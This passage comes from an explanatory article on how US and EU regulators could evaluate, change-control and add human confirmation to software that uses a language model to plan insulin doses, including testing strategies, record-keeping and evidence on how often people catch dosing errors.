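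The approach in the paper would evaluate the software in two stages. The first would test its knowledge, safety behaviour and communication outside the clinic and, if it acts as an agent, its ability to carry out multi-step tasks. The second would confirm its performance in conditions close to real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as saying that the evaluation would apply to "the final user-facing device", not to the language model alone. A maker couldn't rely on the language model's good results in medical exams, and would have to test the model together with the prompt, simulator, acceptance rule and fallback.

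The second stage could be a shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. The planner could write a plan every morning for a month while the patient continues their usual treatment. This would show how often the loop ends in its fallback, how often clinicians object to an accepted plan, and how well the simulator predicts glucose under the usual treatment. But it wouldn't show what would have happened under the planner's doses, so it couldn't measure false acceptances directly. Measuring them directly would require some patients to follow the plans, probably under close supervision at first.

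The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The best argument for this is that no trial can include every request a user might type. For insulin, though, monitoring would detect a dangerous error only after patients had received the doses. It would make more sense to start with a narrow use, such as suggesting meals for a day with no planned exercise, and extend it as data accumulate.

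The FDA updated a separate guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Some software for health professionals is not legally a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. Even when the user is a clinician, it would be hard to argue that they can independently review a day of simulated glucose without seeing the simulator's assumptions.

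### European requirements

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts closed-loop systems in class III, the highest risk class, when a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. Software that only advises on treatment is also in class III if its errors could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin planner could therefore fall into the highest class whether or not it controls the pump, and an independent organisation called a notified body would have to assess it.

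The AI Act treats AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems include risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight, but they had not yet taken effect for medical devices in November 2026. Useful records for the loop would include the user's request, every rejected plan, the simulator's parameters and the version of each component. Without the rejected plans, an investigator couldn't tell whether a harmful plan had passed on the first attempt or after repeated revision.

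### Changing the planner, prompt or simulator

US law lets a device maker agree with the FDA on some future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes, their risks and how it will test them. It can then make the changes without a new submission as long as it stays within the plan.

UpDoc has such a plan, which allows new languages, new insulin products, new ways of entering data and some additional dosing features, including carbohydrate counting. Every change must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and the software must pass all its automated tests. Glucose data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The maker of EndoTool IV Cloud, software for intravenous insulin dosing in hospitals, likewise kept the existing dosing algorithm when it moved the product to the cloud, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA Clears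 EndoTool IV Cloud for Inpatient IV Insulin Dosing Support*.

This separation isn't possible with a planner that chooses doses, because a new language model or prompt can change the treatment. Neither the FDA nor the European Union has specified tests for this kind of loop. The table suggests what a maker could keep fixed and what it would need to test, based on how the parts of the loop depend on each other.

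| What changes | What stays fixed during testing | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Prompt, simulator and acceptance rule | Accepted plans in a second simulator, the fallback rate, and differences between repeated runs |
| Prompt or plan format | Language model, simulator and acceptance rule | The same tests, plus whether the plan keeps the patient's limits and every conditional step |
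| One patient's parameters | Simulator equations, fitting software and permitted ranges | Predictions for days not used in the fitting, and the current plan with the new parameters |
| Simulator equations | Language model, prompt and test cases | Predictions for real patients, the safety margin, and all the planner tests again |

Changing the simulator requires the most work because the simulator affects both the feedback to the planner and the final decision on each plan. Suppose a new version predicts overnight glucose 10 mg/dL higher than the old one. More plans will pass, and the planner may also start adding evening insulin in response to the scores. Testing only old plans in the new simulator would miss this change in the planner's behavior.

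Personal parameters need a different approach, because the software may refit them every week. Asking the FDA about every new value would be impractical, so the maker could instead validate the fitting method once and limit how far a parameter may move. If a patient's estimated insulin sensitivity doubles within a week, the software should stop accepting new plans until someone finds out whether the patient has changed or the sensor is faulty.

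If another company runs the language model, the device maker may not know when it changes. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how makers should detect and respond to such updates, and has given contracts and technical controls as examples. A maker can require a fixed model version in its contract and run the same test requests every day to detect unannounced changes. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) adds that a provider may withdraw a model. The maker then needs a replacement that it has already tested or a device that works without the planner.

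The rarer failures have to be, the more plans a retest needs. As calculated earlier, about 300 accepted plans without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% fail. The software can run this test in a second simulator after every update. Banerjee and Gupta's system took a minute per plan, and at that rate 300 plans would take about five hours.

The FDA is also considering a voluntary file that would let a language model's developer give the agency confidential information, which device makers could then refer to. This would make several devices based on the same model easier to review. The file wouldn't reduce the need to test each loop, since it couldn't show how the model responds to a particular simulator's scores.

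### Whether people catch wrong doses

A maker could require a person to confirm each plan before the device acts on it. The strongest reason is that the user often has information the software lacks. A user can notice that the plan includes a lunch they have cancelled, or that the app recorded the wrong amount of carbohydrate for a snack.

People are much less reliable at catching a wrong dose. In a 2018 randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses gave drugs to a simulated patient. Nurses working alone detected an error in a weight-based dose 9% of the time, compared with 33% when a second nurse also checked. A second nurse raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. These were professionals checking a single drug, and a tired patient checking a full day of insulin doses may well do worse.

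The Omnipod recall supports the same conclusion. The app displayed the dose for the user to confirm before delivery, so an attentive user could have seen that 0.5 units had become 5. Insulet still had to correct the software, because users may confirm a dose without reading it.

Confirmation can also make a device less safe if its designers rely on it too heavily. In the invented example used earlier, the loop carried out an unsafe plan 6% of the time with one attempt and 9.4% of the time with two. If users catch a third of the unsafe plans, confirmation lowers the one-attempt rate to 4%. If the designer then allows a second attempt because a person is checking, the rate rises to 6.3%, slightly above the 6% for one attempt without confirmation.

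The argument against confirmation is that it adds work for people who already have too much. A plan with six user actions a day, the average for Banerjee and Gupta's full system on disrupted days, would need about 2,200 confirmations a year if the user had to approve each action. People who see the same screen that often tend to approve it without reading it. Waiting for approval can also be harmful when the change is urgent, such as an overnight reduction in insulin.

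These arguments favour asking for confirmation only when the user can contribute something. The software can reduce insulin without asking if the simulator shows that the reduction is safe, since a missed confirmation could leave a sleeping user with too much insulin. Before an unusually large bolus, it should ask the user to confirm the meal and its carbohydrate content, and perhaps to do a fingerstick test. Most users can say whether they are about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, but few can judge whether 4.3 units is the correct dose.

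A maker could measure the benefit of user confirmation before release by putting deliberately wrong plans into a usability study. The study should include meals that don't match what the user said, doses that are too large and plans that leave out a snack before exercise. If users catch the wrong meals but approve the wrong doses, the maker shouldn't count confirmation as a safeguard against dosing errors. The study should also run for several weeks, because people may check the first plan much more carefully than the fiftieth.
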